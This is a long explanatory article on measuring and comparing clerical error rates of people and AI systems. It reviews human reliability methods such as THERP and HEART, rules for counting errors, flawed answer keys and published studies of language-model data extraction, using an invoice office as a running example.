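The newest of these methods is IDHEAS, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed the general methodology for it in response to an instruction to propose which HRA models and guidance the agency should use. Analysts consider separately whether people would run out of time and whether they would fail at one of five functions: detecting information, understanding it, deciding, acting, and coordinating with other teams. The commission's staff also searched the research literature for human error data to support the method. This makes it easier to trace a number to a study, but the method still covers the tasks of plant staff, so an analyst would have to judge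 how closely those tasks resemble invoice entry.

The table puts the predictions for plain copying in order, with the measured average among them.

| Method and assumptions | Field error rate | Wrong fields in 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR-H, experienced clerks and a good screen | 0.025% | 50 |
| HEART, most favourable task type | 0.072% | 144 |
| SPAR-H, ordinary conditions | 0.1% | 200 |
| THERP, screen rejects blank fields | 0.2% | 400 |
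| Measured average for single entry | 0.29% | 580 |
| HEART, rapid routine task, counted per invoice | 0.36% | 720 |
| THERP, clerks tick off fields | 0.5% | 1,000 |
| THERP, no safeguard against omissions | 1.2% | 2,400 |
| THERP, invoice treated as a crowded printout | 5.4% | 10,800 |
| HEART, rapid routine task, counted per field | 7.2% | 14,400 |

The highest prediction is 288 times the lowest, although none of the assumptions is absurd. The measured rates for single entry differ by a factor of about 160, so working through all the methods gives a wider range than looking up the published studies.

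### Where the values came from

Swain and Guttmann ranked their sources by relevance to nuclear work. Records from nuclear plants came first, then simulators, process industries such as chemicals, similar jobs elsewhere, experiments on real tasks, and finally laboratory experiments on artificial ones. The more relevant sources generally had less data. Plants filed reports of significant events, but these reports, like an office's file of supplier complaints, left out the errors that staff had caught in time and rarely showed how many chances for error there had been.

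The HEP for recording a number is based on a measurement of copying. Skilled machinists copied six-digit numbers from their own handwriting onto a form and got 0.4% of them wrong. Swain and Guttmann subtracted 0.1 percentage points for misreading, which left an HEP of 0.003. They thought this was too pessimistic, because the machinists were in the middle of a series of calculations and weren't concentrating on the copying. For a person with time to recheck, they chose 0.001.

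Swain and Guttmann similarly reduced the HEP for reading. People who read four-digit clocks as fast as they could made four errors in 800 trials, or 0.5%, including errors of memory and writing. Swain and Guttmann again chose 0.001, because an operator would have time to look twice.

Reading and recording together therefore have an HEP of 0.002 (0.2%), half the machinists' error rate. The pooled single-entry rate of 0.29% falls between the two and differs from each by about the same ratio, so for clerical work the expert adjustment was no more accurate than the raw measurement. The adjustment may still have been right for a control room, where an operator writes down one reading at a time, but a clerk with a stack of invoices is probably more like the machinists.

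Many other entries aren't based on such measurements. For these, Swain and Guttmann usually asked two or three people who knew the task well for their judgement, and in many cases these judgements were the only source. They had some basis, since the experts started from the most similar task with data. But the table doesn't show which values began as error counts.

The handbook makes the modest claim that its HEPs should be good enough for judging the relative merits of different equipment and procedures, and for rough comparisons between plants. THERP is likewise more useful to an invoice office for comparing options than for predicting an absolute error rate. In the office that ticks off fields, omissions make up 0.003 of the predicted 0.005, or 60%, while misreading makes up 20%. A screen that rejects blank fields should therefore help more than a clearer typeface, even if all three HEPs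 were too high by the same factor. This ranking could be wrong if the HEP for omissions alone were badly wrong.

### Testing the predictions

In 1997, Barry Kirwan published one of the few direct tests of the methods. Thirty practising analysts estimated 30 error probabilities for which Kirwan had real data. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, another method from the British nuclear industry. Of all the estimates, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value and 38% were within a factor of three. When the analysts were wrong, they tended to predict too many errors. The estimates of 23 of the 30 analysts correlated significantly with the real values, so most analysts could tell which tasks were more error-prone.

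A prediction that is accurate to within a factor of ten can be useful in reactor safety, where the probabilities span many orders of magnitude. For the office, if the predicted error rate is 0.5%, that margin means the true rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%, or 100 to 10,000 wrong fields. If the vendor's system gets 0.2% of fields wrong, the prediction can't show whether the system is more or less accurate than the clerks.

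Analysts also disagree. In a European benchmark exercise in the 1980s, 15 teams analysed the same nuclear tasks, and their estimates differed by orders of magnitude. Much of the disagreement remained even between teams using the same method. The two readings of an invoice in THERP and the two task types in HEART suggest that choosing one method for the whole office wouldn't remove the disagreement.

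Later researchers compared predictions with the behaviour of real crews. In an international study at a simulator in Halden, Norway, about a dozen teams of analysts predicted how 14 crews would handle simulated emergencies. In a follow-up at a US plant's simulator, more than one team applied each method, so that the researchers could separate differences between methods from differences between analysts. Predictions varied substantially in both studies, and no method was clearly best. Part of the problem was the qualitative analysis done before the calculation, because analysts who misunderstood what would make a scenario difficult couldn't correct their estimates by using a better table.

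Even a good simulator study can provide little information about how often rare errors occur. If none of 14 crews makes a particular mistake, its true probability could still be as high as 19% at the usual 95% confidence level. By contrast, an office that checks 14,000 fields would expect to find about 40 errors at the pooled single-entry rate.

In 2006 the US nuclear regulator published its own evaluation of methods, in which reviewers compared each method with a list of good practices. As Kelly and Boring summarise them, these include using a team from several disciplines, walking through the plant, allowing for performance-shaping factors and dependence, and checking that the HEPs look reasonable. The reviewers didn't compare the methods' figures with error counts, so a method could do well on every practice and still predict the wrong error rate.

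Analysts can use local data, where available, to correct the models. *Human error model adaptation and validation for Savannah River Site nonreactor facilities* describes how analysts at a US nuclear site compared their human error models with the site's own data and calibrated the results where appropriate. Bell and Swain also tell analysts to replace the handbook's HEPs whenever they can find better data. An invoice office can nearly always find better data by checking a few hundred of its own invoices.

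### Using the procedure for AI

Much of the procedure works whether a person or a machine enters the invoice. An analyst can list the fields, decide what counts as one opportunity for error, write down the errors that could occur in each field, and ask which conditions make them more likely. The analyst can use the same method to list the errors for a person and for a machine, but shouldn't copy the list from one to the other.

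The human error probabilities don't carry over to AI systems, because they come from people reading clocks and copying numbers. An AI system's error rate could be far below 0.001 on a printed amount and far above it on a handwritten correction beside that amount, and expert judgement about machinists can't establish either rate.

The human multipliers don't apply to AI either. A person's first six months in a job have no obvious counterpart in software. Swain and Guttmann cite two old studies in which accident rates rose by about 40% when the temperature exceeded 80°F, but heat in an office is no reason to expect more errors from a model running in a data centre elsewhere. SPAR-H's tenfold multiplier for poor ergonomics is for a person using a screen, while an AI system may receive the invoice as a file. Other conditions, such as faint scans, could affect both clerks and AI, but there is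 no reason to assume the same factor applies to both.

An office can measure a multiplier for an AI system directly. Suppose the system processes 4,000 fields from clean scans and 4,000 similar fields from poor scans, and makes 8 errors in the clean batch and 40 in the poor one. The error rates are 0.2% and 1%, so poor scans have a multiplier of 5. If a tenth of the office's invoices are poor scans, the expected overall rate is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.28%, or 560 wrong fields in 200,000. With only eight errors in the clean batch, the multiplier would be uncertain. Having a clerk enter the same fields would show whether poor scans increase the human error rate as much.

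The combined effect of two problems may differ from the product of their multipliers. If poor scans multiply errors by 5 and an unfamiliar layout multiplies them by 4, THERP's arithmetic gives a multiplier of 20 for a poor scan of an unfamiliar layout, but the true figure could be 6 or 60. To measure it, the office would have to include invoices with both problems in the test and count the errors on them separately.

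Swain and Guttmann were more willing to borrow ratios than absolute error rates from laboratory experiments, because the ratio between two conditions depends less on how strictly the experimenter scores the answers. Similarly, a vendor's test of an AI might give a fair idea of how much poor scans raise the error rate, even if the test's overall accuracy figure doesn't apply to the office's invoices.

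Any measured value also needs a note of the conditions under which it was measured. Bell and Swain list the assumptions behind the handbook's HEPs, among them normal plant conditions, no protective clothing, adequate lighting and at least six months' experience. For an AI system, the note would name the model version, its instructions and settings, and the mix of documents in the test.

### When the system keeps changing

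One objection to these methods is that they are too static for AI. A THERP analysis describes a fixed series of actions with a fixed probability for each error, which suits a reactor procedure that stays the same for years. An AI vendor may replace the model several times a year, and the office may change its instructions every week. The clerks' behavior also changes as they learn what the system gets wrong or stop checking its work. Kelly and Boring note that new tools and technologies bring new opportunities for error. They also mention dynamic modelling as a possible third generation of HRA methods, so the concern about static analysis isn't limited to AI.

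The objection is a good argument against relying on a table of AI error probabilities, because a value from last year's model could be too high or too low for the current one. It is a weaker argument against the procedure, because the office can keep the same task breakdown and count of opportunities for error and measure the error rates again. Bell and Swain already treat an analysis as something to repeat as new information comes in. That information arrives slowly in a nuclear plant, but an office can get it overnight by running last month's invoices through a new model.

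Repeating the measurement still takes work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 0.2% to 0.4%, the office would need about 12,000 fields, or 600 invoices, from each version. Running the same invoices through both versions reduces the work, because staff already have the correct answers from the first round. A small office might reasonably test only the fields where an error would be expensive.

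New measurements aren't enough if an update introduces a new kind of error, such as a plausible but wrong invoice number where the old version would have left the field blank. After each update, someone also has to review the individual errors to see whether the list of possible errors, and the checks that depend on it, need to change.

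## Counting errors the same way for people and AI

An office that tests its clerks and its AI system on its own invoices can still get the comparison wrong if it counts their errors under different rules. The choice of denominator alone can produce the twofold difference that Garza and colleagues warn about.

*Measuring Data Quality* (2023), a chapter of a guide for clinical data managers, gives the example of two vendors who inspect the same database and each find 10 errors. One divides by all 100,000 fields and reports an error rate of 0.01%. The other leaves out the fields that the software fills in by default, divides by the remaining 50,000 and reports 0.02%.

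The error rate on invoices also depends on which fields are counted. Suppose the accounts software automatically fills in five of the 20 fields on each invoice, such as the currency and the date of entry. If the clerks make 580 errors, their error rate is 0.29% of all 200,000 fields, but 0.39% of the 150,000 they type. If a vendor counts the automatic fields and the clerks don't, the vendor would look better with the same number of errors.

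The office also has to decide what counts as one error. *Measuring Data Quality* asks whether a date with the wrong month and year has one error or two, and how to count a mistake in a heading that someone types once and the software copies onto every page. A clerk who picks the wrong supplier from a list may enter a wrong name, address and bank account with one click, while an AI system that reads the three fields separately might get only the address wrong. Counting wrong fields gives the clerk three errors and the AI system one, while counting wrong decisions gives them one each. Counting fields better reflects the state of the ledger, but counting decisions is closer to the HRA concept of an error opportunity.

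The averaging method can affect the error rate even more. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a test of software that extracts data from business documents, scores each document separately and then averages the scores. Suppose a system gets two fields wrong on a 20-field invoice and none wrong on a 980-field statement. The average error rate per document is 5%, but only 0.2% of all fields are wrong.

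The last choice is when to count errors. Clerks catch some of their own mistakes before saving, and some AI systems also check their work. The coding agents in *ExtractBench*, for example, can test and revise an answer before returning it. It is fairest to count errors when the clerk or system hands over a finished invoice, before anyone else reviews it.

### Blanks, formats and partly correct answers

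In the study of newborns' hospital files, the error rate was 3.04% when only filled fields were counted and about 1.2% when blank fields were included. Errors in blank fields should still be counted, because a clerk or an AI system can enter a value that isn't on the page. Suppose 50,000 of the office's fields should be blank, and the AI system invents a value for 100 of them and gets 600 of the other 150,000 wrong. The manager learns more from separate rates of 0.2% for blank fields and 0.4% for filled ones than from the combined 0.35%.

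Even careful researchers score the same answer differently. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 10,656 receipts, tickets and hotel bills. The table shows how five answers score under that paper's general rules and under those of *ExtractBench*.

| Correct value | Answer given | Zhang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
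| blank | blank | right | right |
| blank amount | 0 | wrong | right |
| Acme Ltd | ACME LTD | wrong | right |
| Acme Company | Acme Co. | wrong, unless the answer key lists it | right, if an AI judge accepts it |
| 2019-03-28 | 28 March 2019 | right | wrong |

A system that gave these answers could score 40% on one test and 80% on the other. Neither set of rules suits every office. Treating zero as blank is harmless for an optional discount, but an invoice with zero tax may need different treatment from one on which the supplier forgot to state the tax. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (2025), an invoice test, ignores differences in spacing and date format but counts differences in a number's commas and dots as errors. This is sensible because "1.000" means a thousand in Germany and one in Britain.

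Clerks have an advantage because their entry screen probably forces every date into one format, while an AI system may return dates as plain text. If the office's software would convert that text correctly, the office should convert it before counting errors.

Errors in lists have to be counted differently, because a system that returns nine of an invoice's ten lines may have made no error in any field it filled. Researchers therefore often report both recall, the share of the correct items that the system found, and precision, the share of the items it returned that are correct. A missing line lowers recall, and an invented or duplicated line lowers precision.

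A system can also return nothing for a document. Zhang and colleagues score that document as zero instead of dropping it. If an AI system crashed on 100 of the office's 10,000 invoices, this rule would add 2,000 wrong fields and raise the error rate by one percentage point. Without the rule, crashes on the hardest invoices would lower the system's measured error rate.

### From wrong fields to wrong invoices

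A manager may care more about how many invoices need fixing than about how many fields are wrong. If errors are independent, so that a mistake in one field makes a mistake in another no more likely, the conversion is simple. For a field error rate p and n fields per record:

record error rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the pooled single-entry rate of 0.29%, a 20-field invoice has a 5.6% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.9971²⁰). The office's 580 wrong fields would fall on about 564 invoices.

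Real errors tend to cluster. *Open access tools for quality-assured and efficient data entry* (Shewade, Vidhubala and colleagues, 2017) describes a tobacco survey in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Ten clerks, working in pairs, double-entered the answers of 32,945 households and 111,363 people. The error rates below are averages across districts and city zones.

| Form | Fields | Fields with errors | Records with errors, if independent | Records with errors, as found |
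|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 17 | 0.5% | 8% | 4% |
| Individual | 160 | 0.7% | 68% | 24% |

On both forms, fewer records had errors than would be expected if errors occurred independently. The individual form averaged about 1.1 errors per record, but only 24% of its records had any, and those averaged between four and five each.

The published table contains an error, because it lists errors in 3% of household records but 8% of household fields for the district of Dindigul, which is impossible when every record has the same number of fields. Without the 8% figure, the average for household fields would fall to about 0.3%. If errors were independent, about 5% of records would then contain one, close to the 4% that Shewade and colleagues found, so the short form is weak evidence that errors cluster.

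The long form is better evidence. In two districts, Karur and Thanjavur, about 6% of fields had errors but only 11% to 12% of records did, or 80 or more wrong fields per bad record. Perhaps a clerk typed a run of answers into the wrong columns, or the software compared two different people's forms. The figures could also be misprints. But even with both districts excluded, if errors were independent, about half of the records would have contained one, twice as many as actually did. Part of this remaining gap comes from differences between districts, since some pairs of clerks made far more errors than others.

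Shewade and colleagues counted every mismatch between the two clerks as an error, which is another counting rule that can change a rate by a factor of two. Either clerk could have been wrong, so if both were equally accurate, one clerk working alone would have made about half as many errors.

The invoice office's 580 wrong fields could affect 564 invoices if the errors are independent, or as few as 29 if every field on those invoices is wrong. Clerks and an AI system could therefore have the same field error rate and leave very different amounts of repair work. The office should count wrong fields and wrong invoices separately, because it can't reliably calculate one from the other.

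### Mistakes in the answer key

Suppose an AI system gets 0.2% of fields wrong, and the office checks its output against double-entered data with an error rate of 0.14%, the pooled rate for that method. Over 200,000 fields, the system makes 400 errors and the double-entered data contains 280. If the two are never wrong on the same field, the office will find 680 mismatches and conclude that the system's error rate is 0.34%. In 41% of those mismatches, the system is right and the double-entered data is wrong.

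Identical errors have the opposite effect, because they produce no mismatch. The system's true error rate is 0.2% in every row of the next table.

| Identical errors in the system's output and the key | Mismatches | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 680 | 0.34% |
| 100 | 480 | 0.24% |
| 280 | 120 | 0.06% |

An office that knows its key's error rate can at least put limits on the system's true error rate. That rate can't be lower than the mismatch rate minus the key's error rate, or higher than the sum of the two. With a mismatch rate of 0.34% and a key error rate of 0.14%, the system's true error rate is between 0.20% and 0.48%.

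Answer keys often contain more errors than this. Wang and colleagues had experts check samples of their receipt data and sent back any batch in which a field was less than 97% accurate. The final key was 98.7% accurate, so a flawless system would appear to get about 1.3% of fields wrong, more than four times the pooled error rate for single entry.

Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond human gold standards*, measured the errors in an answer key that two reviewers and an adjudicator had made from 1,020 abstracts of medical trials. The reviewers recorded whether each trial tested a drug and how many patients took part. Eight small language models then did the same work, and another reviewer rechecked the key wherever at least four models agreed on a different answer. That reviewer corrected 38 of the 88 rechecked answers on the drug question and 18 of the 45 on the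 number of patients. The original key was therefore 96.3% accurate on drugs and 98.3% accurate on patient numbers.

The true accuracy may be lower, because the reviewer didn't recheck abstracts on which most models agreed with the key. But the reviewer could see the models' reasons, which may have swayed some close decisions in the models' favor.

Rechecking only the answers where the system and the answer key disagree favours the system. Corrections to the key can turn the system's apparent errors into correct answers, but nobody looks for errors that the system and the key share. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, researchers went back to the original papers whenever they noticed a problem in the human answers during the evaluation. This is better than leaving known mistakes in the key, but it also needs a random check of matching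 answers.

AI-made keys have the same weakness. For real documents, Zhang and colleagues accepted a value as a candidate for the key when every extraction system in their pool agreed on it, and had people or coding agents examine the disagreements. If all the systems made the same mistake, it could enter the key and count as correct. Zhang and colleagues also work for the company that sells one of the tested products, which is another reason for people to check the agreed values.

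Some disagreements come from unclear definitions rather than slips. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, researchers corrected about a third of the human "data sharing" labels they audited, mostly because people had disagreed about what the term covered. Similarly, if an office has never decided whether a ladder counts as maintenance or equipment, it can't say whether the clerk or the AI system chose the wrong cost code.

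### The American Medical Directory

Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026) faced this problem on a large scale in *The American Medical Directory Panel*. They used five AI-assisted workflows to extract entries from the 1912 and 1921 editions of a printed directory of American doctors, each with roughly 140,000 to 150,000 entries. An entry gives a doctor's name, birth year, medical school and other details in a line or two of abbreviations under a town heading. A workflow that misses one heading can put every doctor below it in the wrong town.

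For comparison, the researchers had a complete, double-entered manual transcription from 2022, before language models were commonly used for this work. The comparison covered 903 pages from the 1912 edition and 1,036 from the 1921 edition, with about 124,000 transcribed entries in each.

Four workflows used text from the same commercial text-recognition software. The first gave this text and the page images to a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The second split the text into fields using a fixed set of rules written with AI coding agents. The third merged the results of the first two. The fourth gave the text to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model that anyone can download and run. The fifth workflow gave the same model text from open-source recognition software.

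| Workflow | 1912 precision | 1912 recall | 1921 precision | 1921 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with text and images | 94.9% | 94.4% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Fixed rules | 97.5% | 97.4% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini and fixed rules combined | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek, commercial text recognition | 97.7% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek, open-source text recognition | 96.5% | 93.6% | 94.9% | 92.7% |

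Recall is the share of transcribed entries that a workflow recovered, and precision is the share of its entries that match a transcribed one. Two entries match if they have the same page and name, though the town and state settle some ambiguous cases. Matched entries can still differ in other fields. For the 1921 data, the Gemini workflow recovered 94.1% of entries but gave the same city as the transcription for only 85.7%.

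Dahl and colleagues insist that these figures measure agreement, not accuracy, because nobody knows the transcription's own error rate. If the machine and the transcription err independently and never make the same mistake, their agreement rate is (1 − the machine's error rate) × (1 − the transcription's error rate). This equation has two unknowns, so a 97% agreement rate could mean that the machine is 97% accurate and the transcription is perfect, or the other way round.

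Some of the mismatches clearly come from the transcription. The transcription for 1912 had no usable name for about 1,500 entries, so no workflow could match them. These make up more than half of the 2,716 entries that the combined workflow appeared to miss, and leaving them out would raise its recall from 97.8% to 99.0%. The researchers excluded pages that the transcribers had only partly covered. Including those pages would lower precision for 1921 by about 1.6 percentage points for every workflow, because correctly extracted entries that the transcribers had skipped would count as errors.

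Other choices favour the machines. For the combined workflow, agreement on the county in 1921 rose from about 91% to 97% after the researchers applied a set of cleaning rules. They chose those rules by checking candidates against the same transcription they later used for scoring, so the improvement might be smaller on a new directory.

The study can't show whether people or machines read the directory better, and Dahl and colleagues don't claim that it does. The transcribers worked from poorer scans than the machines did, and some parts were illegible. The researchers plan to settle disagreements by checking the page images, which would show how accurate each version is. A fair test of skill would also need people to read the better scans.

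The cost difference is much clearer. Manual transcription cost €14.70 per page, compared with about €0.03 in processing charges for the Gemini workflow, excluding engineering and review.

On the difference between agreement and accuracy, Dahl and colleagues cite *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a guide for economists who use AI to turn documents into data. Dell and Rambachan argue that an answer has no special authority just because a person gave it. A person's answer is useful as a reference if someone can trace it to a written rule and check that the person followed the rule. They also regard agreement between AI models as weak evidence, because models with similar designs and training data tend to make similar errors.

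Dell and Rambachan recommend a modest sample that researchers prepare under close supervision, because a large set of unreliable answers can't be used to correct another. For the invoice office, a few hundred invoices carefully checked against the originals would be a better answer key than 10,000 past entries of unknown quality.

### A fair comparison

The office should write its counting rules before anyone enters an invoice. The rules should also specify whether a correct answer must match the document or the underlying facts. *Who labels best?*, a comparison of methods for labelling radiology reports, counts a label as correct if it matches what the report states, even if the radiologist misread the scan. Likewise, if a supplier bills £500 for a £450 order, the correct entry for the invoice amount is £500, and noticing the overcharge is a separate task.

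Clerks and the AI system should then process the same randomly chosen invoices under the same conditions. Both should have the same instructions, including any explanation of how to tell a delivery date from an invoice date, and the same access to purchase orders. Both should also have the same time limit per invoice, based on the office's normal pace, and the system can use any spare time to check its work. The clerks shouldn't use another AI tool during the test unless they use one in their normal work, because the human error rate would then partly reflect that tool's performance.

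Published comparisons often leave these conditions out. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests for AI models that work with images. Only 49 gave a human result, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, asks for the number of people, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI's. An office could record the same details in half a page.

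When the clerk and the system disagree, an adjudicator should check the original invoice without knowing who gave which answer. The adjudicator should see both answers in the same format and in random order, since a distinctive date style could reveal which answer came from the system. The adjudicator should also check a random sample of the matching answers for shared errors.

Because people and the AI have processed the same invoices, the office can compare their results field by field. Here is an invented result for 600 invoices, or 12,000 fields.

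| | AI system right | AI system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clerk right** | 11,914 | 26 |
| **Clerk wrong** | 50 | 10 |

The clerks got 60 fields wrong (0.5%) and the AI system 36 (0.3%). Ten of these fields were wrong on both sides, possibly because the invoices were unclear, and they don't affect the difference between the two. Of the other 76 errors, the clerks made 50 and the system 26. If all 76 were independent and the two sides equally accurate, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 100 tests. The evidence is weaker if errors cluster on the same invoices, because they are then not independent. If 20 of the system's 26 errors came from one misread invoice, for example, the office should also compare the number of wrong invoices.

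The adjudicator should also grade each error's severity without knowing whether a person or the AI made it. *Measuring Data Quality* reports that organisations commonly accept up to 10 errors per 10,000 critical fields and 20 to 100 per 10,000 less important fields. In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, reviewers treated an error as acceptable if a human reviewer might reasonably make it and it didn't affect the interpretation of a study. A comparison with people should use only the second condition, because the first excuses human-like mistakes and penalises unfamiliar ones that may do no more harm.

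For invoices, a serious error might be one that would send money to the wrong account or pay the wrong amount. Suppose six of the clerks' 60 errors are serious, compared with 12 of the AI system's 36. The system then makes 40% fewer errors overall but twice as many serious ones.

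## AI and human error rates measured side by side

A systematic review gathers the studies on a medical question and records details of each in a common table, such as how many patients took part and how they fared. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of filling in that table during six ongoing reviews. People extracted the data in the traditional method, while in the AI-assisted method the language model Claude extracted the data and a person then checked it. The reviews yielded 9,341 items from 63 studies, and the adjudicators didn't know which method had produced which answer.

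| | People only | Claude, checked by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Items wrong or missing | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Items with a major error | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Recall | 86.5% | 89.4% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 99.2% |

The AI-assisted method made about 190 fewer errors overall but only about 20 fewer major errors, and the difference in major errors could easily be due to chance. The most common error with both methods was a missing item. When either method returned a value, it was right about 99% of the time. The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers had trouble tracking time consistently.

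The 9.0% is the error rate of Claude and the checkers working together. If the checkers caught half of Claude's errors and introduced none, Claude's own error rate would have been 18%; if they caught three-quarters, it would have been 36%. A manager who took the study as proof that AI makes fewer mistakes than people and let the checkers go could end up with far more errors than before.

Even with blinded adjudicators, the error counts involved some judgement. The two methods disagreed on 22.8% of items, but their error rates add up to only 20.0%. If these figures cover the same items, the adjudicators must have accepted two different answers for at least 260 of them, perhaps because one answer was just more detailed than the other. In a preprint of the study, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, the researchers call the reference standard "enhanced human data extraction".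 Any mistakes it shares with the human-only method would make that method look more accurate than it was.

The three versions of Claude date from 2023 and 2024, and a current model's first drafts would probably leave the checkers less to correct. It's harder to say how much the finished tables would improve, because checkers who rarely find an error may look less carefully.

### Long patient records

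AI drafts helped much more when people had more to read. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) asked two resident doctors, a fellow and a medical student to fill in a research database from the hospital records of 20 patients each. Each person searched the records by hand for ten patients and, for the other ten, corrected answers from MedGemma 3, a fairly small Google model that the hospital ran on its own computers. The screen showed each answer beside the note it came from.

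The clinicians got 68% of answers right by hand and took a median of 9.4 minutes per patient. When they corrected the model's answers, they got 89% right in 3.6 minutes. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement in accuracy is wide, from about 10 to 32 percentage points.

The median patient had 279 notes of roughly 1,500 characters each, about as much text as a novel. Nobody can read that in nine minutes, so the clinicians working by hand must have searched the notes and skipped parts of them. The improvement was greatest for facts scattered across several notes and much smaller for prominent ones. An AI draft might therefore help a clerk a great deal with tracing a disputed payment through years of correspondence, but less with copying a one-page invoice.

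One experienced clinician labelled the records to make this study's answer key, which matched only 81% of the answers on which independent raters agreed. In the other 19%, either the raters had made the same mistake or the key was wrong. Both accuracy figures are therefore doubtful, but the difference between them is more reliable because the researchers scored both methods against the same key.

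Neuse and colleagues also tested MedGemma without a person, and it scored 69.3%. The clinicians scored 68%, but on a different set of variables. The model's score is an average over twelve variables, including three that the researchers scored as zero because it had extracted nothing for them. On the other nine, it averaged 92%. Whether the model alone was as good as a person or much better depends on how much those three variables matter.

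### AI without a checker

Two 2026 studies measured people and unaided AI on the same medical reports. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared a human research assistant with three AI models on 49 ultrasound reports. Each had to fill in 185 fields per report, and an expert sonographer had prepared and double-checked the correct answers.

The research assistant got 98.40% of fields right. The best model, gpt-oss:20b, got 86.02%, followed by Llama 3 8B with 80.53% and Mistral 7B with 78.89%. The assistant averaged about three wrong fields per report, and the best model about 26. On a few reports the best model scored below 65%, with at least 65 wrong fields each.

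Li and colleagues chose these small models, which run on a personal computer with one graphics card, because some clinics can't send patient reports to an outside company. The result is relevant to offices with that restriction, but it is a poor guide to the accuracy of the frontier models that most vendors use. The human figure comes from one person doing one clinic's task, so another assistant might have done noticeably worse.

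The 86% figure is also in some doubt. The paper gives the best model's accuracy separately for dates, numbers, categories and free text, and those figures average only about 78% when weighted by the number of fields of each type. The research assistant was clearly more accurate than the model by either figure.

A larger model did much better in *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* (Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on 300 German radiology reports at a Swiss hospital. The best was gpt-oss:120b, from the same family as the model in the ultrasound study. OpenAI released it in August 2025 for anyone to download.

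| Task | Human accuracy | gpt-oss:120b accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recording whether each body site has metastases | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Naming the original cancer | 95.2% | 94.0% |
| Classifying the response to treatment | 86.0% | 78.3% |

The researchers decided in advance to count a model as no worse than people if it came within five percentage points of them. The model met this standard on the first two tasks but not on the third. Reports usually name a metastasis outright, but a reader often has to infer the response to treatment from the wording, much as a clerk has to infer a cost code.

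People and the model had similar accuracy on metastases, but accuracy is a poor measure here because only 193 of the 2,634 sites had one. A clerk who wrote "absent" every time would have been 92.7% accurate. The published precision and F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall) imply that people missed about 17 of the 193 metastases, while the model missed about 49. The model raised fewer false alarms, about 15 compared with 27. An office that tests an AI system on a rare event, such as a duplicate invoice, should report misses and false alarms separately.

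The answer key also favoured the human coders. Two coders read every report, and when they agreed, their answer was treated as correct. A coder's mistake therefore counted only if the other coder had answered differently, which makes the human error rate roughly half the rate of disagreement. For example, the coders disagreed on 3.4% of metastasis sites, and their measured error rate was 1.6%. If both coders made the same mistake and the model answered correctly, the model was marked wrong.

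In another comparison, AI working without help outperformed people. *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* tested how well models and people could send patients with rare diseases to the right hospital department. Fourteen models averaged 59.8%, nurses 49.1% and people with no medical training 45.7%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 65.6%, and the best nurse 52.6%.

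Directing enquiries to the right department is clerical work in many organisations, but this version depends on medical knowledge that few clerks have. The cases also appear to come from publications, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

### Studies with no human error rate

Many tests of AI on clerical work treat the human answers as perfect. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (2026), Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues tested two strong commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Both companies have since released better models. Each model extracted 384 items, 48 from each of eight papers on repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients.

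GPT-5.2 got 328 items fully right (85.4%) and Gemini 326 (84.9%). Many of the other answers were incomplete rather than wrong, such as an average without its range. GPT-5.2 got 6.5% of items outright wrong and Gemini 5.5%. The models took 27 and 36 minutes, and together they cost $3.22. According to the abstract, at least one model was fully right on 95.1% of items, but adding up the categories in the paper's results table gives only 88.3%.

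Two medical students independently extracted the data for the answer key and settled their differences, and a resident doctor then checked the result. The study has no human error rate because this final version was correct by definition. Scoring each student's first draft by the same strict rules as the models' answers would have provided one, showing whether a student working alone gets more or less than 85% of items right.

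People make many errors in this kind of work. The human-only method in Gartlehner and colleagues' study had an error rate of 11.0%, and *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites a review that found rates of 15% to over 40% for single reviewers. The models in the knee study could therefore be better or worse than a typical student.

Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, likewise used an earlier human review as the benchmark. The AI features of a commercial review platform scored 72.93% on data extraction. The researchers report no error rate for the human review, so the other 27% may include places where the software was right.

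*AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* reports that an AI system recorded a patient outcome that the human reviewers had missed. It also reports close agreement between the AI system and the reviewers, and a time saving of more than 90%. But as in Dahl and colleagues' study of the medical directory, agreement isn't the same as accuracy.

The study closest to the invoice office's work has no human baseline either. Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, tested two models on 2,400 artificial invoices based on those of Spanish electricity companies. Software generated the invoices from known values, so the correct answers were certain. The better model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, dates from 2024 and is several generations old.

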